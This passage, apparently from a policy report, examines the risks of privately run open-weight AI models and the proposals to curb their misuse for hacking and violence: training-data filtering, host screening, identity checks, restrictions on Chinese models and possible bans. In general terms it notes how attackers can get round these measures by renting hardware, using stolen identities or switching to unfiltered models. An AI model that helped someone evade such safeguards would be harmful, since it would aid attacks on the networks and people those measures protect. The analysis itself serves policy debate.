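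The comparison with a diary works well for someone who discusses a divorce with a local model, but badly for someone whose agent probes thousands of companies' networks overnight, because a right to private thought does not cover acting on other people's property. The targets can also see an attack on their networks, so better monitoring on their side is another way to catch it besides monitoring by the provider. Losing the provider's early warning matters more when a person talks to a model about hurting someone, because that person may give no outward sign until it is too late.

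### Whether hardware costs keep attackers out

Few individuals can run the strongest models at home. A pair of GPU servers that can run the released version of Kimi K3 costs about $740,000, and cheaper machines are slow. Defenders of open weights sometimes argue that this naturally limits misuse.

The cost of hardware does little to limit well-funded attackers. In early 2024, one company reportedly paid the ransomware group Dark Angels $75 million, enough to buy about a hundred pairs of eight-chip H200 servers. Renting sixteen H200 chips costs about $8,000 a week at the lowest price, a small expense for a gang that can extort millions. Intelligence agencies have their own data centres.

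Attackers may not need the largest model. On Moonshot AI's test of exploiting real software flaws, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, above the 81% of the much larger K3.1 Pro. A compressed version of DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash ran on antirez's laptop. If V4.1-Flash is a similar size, many more people could run a strong hacking model than could afford a K3 server, though heavy compression would probably lower its score.

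Hardware prices limit casual users, who have to accept a weaker model or send their prompts to a host. This limit matters little for the risk of violence, because a small model on a gaming PC can hold a long conversation about a grudge, and a stronger model would add little to the danger.

### The proposals

Most proposals act on developers, hosts or companies, and almost none would affect a private person who already has the files.

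| Proposal | Who backs it | Latest known status | Effect on a person who already has the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous knowledge before release | Moonshot AI and some other developers | Voluntary; already in use | None |
| Monitoring by hosts | OpenRouter, for child sexual abuse material | Voluntary; began in October 2026 | None at home |
| Identity checks at cloud companies | US Commerce Department, in a 2024 proposal | Not final by the end of 2025 | None at home |
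| Limits on Chinese models in sensitive work | The Republican chairmen of two House committees | Recommendations, published 20 November 2026 | Only if they use the model for that work |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Some US officials have discussed it; Representative Moolenaar supports disclosure | Under discussion in November 2026 | None for private use |
| Chinese export controls on AI hacking tools | Chinese government | Draft, open for comment in October 2026 | None on copies already abroad |
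| Ban on importing Chinese AI | US Senator Josh Hawley, in a 2025 bill | Not law | Probably none |

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to keep the knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and simulated practice tasks, but kept general programming.

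To measure the effect, the company compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks in the company's exploit test, and the other version solved 90.5%. The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks but still solved most of them.

Two things probably limited what the cuts achieved. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it, so a model that is good at programming will be fairly good at hacking. Moonshot AI also built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the cuts could keep new material out but could not erase what K3 had already learned.

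Moonshot AI's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts kept K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test below that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have exceeded.

Filtering training data seems better suited to specialised knowledge. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models from scratch on text without material about biological threats. These models were far more resistant than models with ordinary safeguards to later training on that material, and they lost little general ability. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. OpenAI filtered similar material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models.

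Filtering reduces the danger without anyone reading a prompt, which is an important advantage for people who care about privacy. But it depends on every leading developer adopting it. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download GLM-5.3 instead, and anyone who already has an older, unfiltered model can keep using it.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading US labs the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This is a think tank's proposal, not a bill, and it would apply only to labs that accepted the deal. It would give self-hosters more models to choose from.

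### Checks at hosts and cloud companies

OpenRouter's screening covers only child sexual abuse material. A law requiring hosts to screen for hacking and violence as well would close the easiest route for people banned by OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also bring back the false reports and human review that lawyers and novelists moved to hosts to avoid.

Such a duty would conflict with the purpose of hardware enclaves. One compromise would be to run the filter inside the enclave and let it send out only an alert. Users could see from the published program that the filter was there, and many would presumably go elsewhere.

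Identity checks are less intrusive. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The idea had support from both parties, since the Biden administration drafted the proposal to carry out an order that President Trump had signed in 2021. The department had not finalized it by the end of 2025. The ownership checks in November's chip rule apply only to corporate customers.

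Under the 2024 proposal, renting a GPU to run a finished model would have triggered the identity check but not the report on training. The cloud company would have identified the customer without having to look at any prompts. After an attack, investigators could have traced a rented machine to the customer if the customer had given a real name. Criminals can use stolen identities or hijacked servers, so such checks would mostly catch careless ones. The checks would also make things harder for a journalist in a dangerous country who needs to rent a machine anonymously.

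Neither kind of check applies to a model running on a person's own hardware. If hosts became much stricter, some users would buy their own machines instead, which would be easiest for those with the most money and the most to hide.

### The House report and the disclosure plan

The most prominent political effort in Washington targets Chinese models, whether or not anyone monitors their use. In its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China announced the results of an inquiry that began in April with letters to American companies. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, ran the inquiry with Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee. They examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had come to use Chinese open-weight models.

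The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They consider models harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. Barry estimates a similar gap of six to seven months, so the disagreement is mainly about whether half a year is a safe margin.

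Smalley (2026) lists several of the report's twelve recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. Congress or a federal agency would have to act on these recommendations. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which leaves little time for a new bill.

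None of this would affect a hobbyist who runs Qwen at home. A consultant who used the same copy to draft a report for a federal agency might break the contract, even though the prompts never left the house. The rule would depend on who made the model, so the consultant could comply by switching to an American one.

The chairmen also call for an American open-weight initiative, so they do not object to open weights as such. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes an earlier bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If these efforts succeed, people will have more good models to run without monitoring.

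Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder disclosure plan, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The aim is to discourage such use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. China's embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

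Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American service providers. A disclosure rule might not distinguish this from sending customers' data to China, although the difference matters greatly for privacy. As described, the plan would apply to companies, not private users. Reuters does not say whether it would exempt small businesses, such as a law firm running Qwen on an office computer.

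### Limits from China

Because self-hosters rely heavily on Chinese developers, a decision by the Chinese government could affect them more than any measure Congress is considering. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

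A general model like K3.1 Pro can do some of this work without being designed for it. If the final rules cover such models and treat publishing weights as an export, Chinese developers might have to remove more hacking capabilities from their models or stop publishing the best ones. The House report adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models for separate reasons. People abroad would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

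### A ban

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on which act the law forbids.

A ban on publishing new weights would be the easiest restriction to enforce, because only a few dozen companies can train a leading model and most people download from one website. It would slow the spread of new abilities if the United States and China both adopted it. If only one did, the other's developers would supply everyone. The ban would not affect existing copies.

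A ban on downloading would be much harder to enforce. The released version of Kimi K3 fits on one large hard drive, and people could share it as they share pirated films. Senator Hawley's 2025 bill would forbid importing AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. A new download from a Chinese developer would probably count as an import, but a copy already in the United States probably would not. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

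Sanctions could have a similar effect. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctions would stop Americans from paying those companies for access. Their effect on free downloads is less clear, because the main US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and no court has decided whether weights qualify.

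Only a ban on possession would affect people who already have the files. Such a ban can work for a narrow category, such as image generators made for child sexual abuse images, which a UK bill would cover. To enforce a ban on general models, the police would have to search home computers for files that millions of people have downloaded for lawful reasons. In the United States, such a law would also face a free speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects software source code as speech, though it is less clear that weights qualify, because no person writes them.

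No major government is close to a general ban on open weights. In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions but recommended watching for new risks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged developers to publish open weights. The evidence of hacking risks has become much stronger since then, and a serious attack that investigators traced to a downloaded model could quickly increase support for restrictions, though these would not remove the copies people already have.
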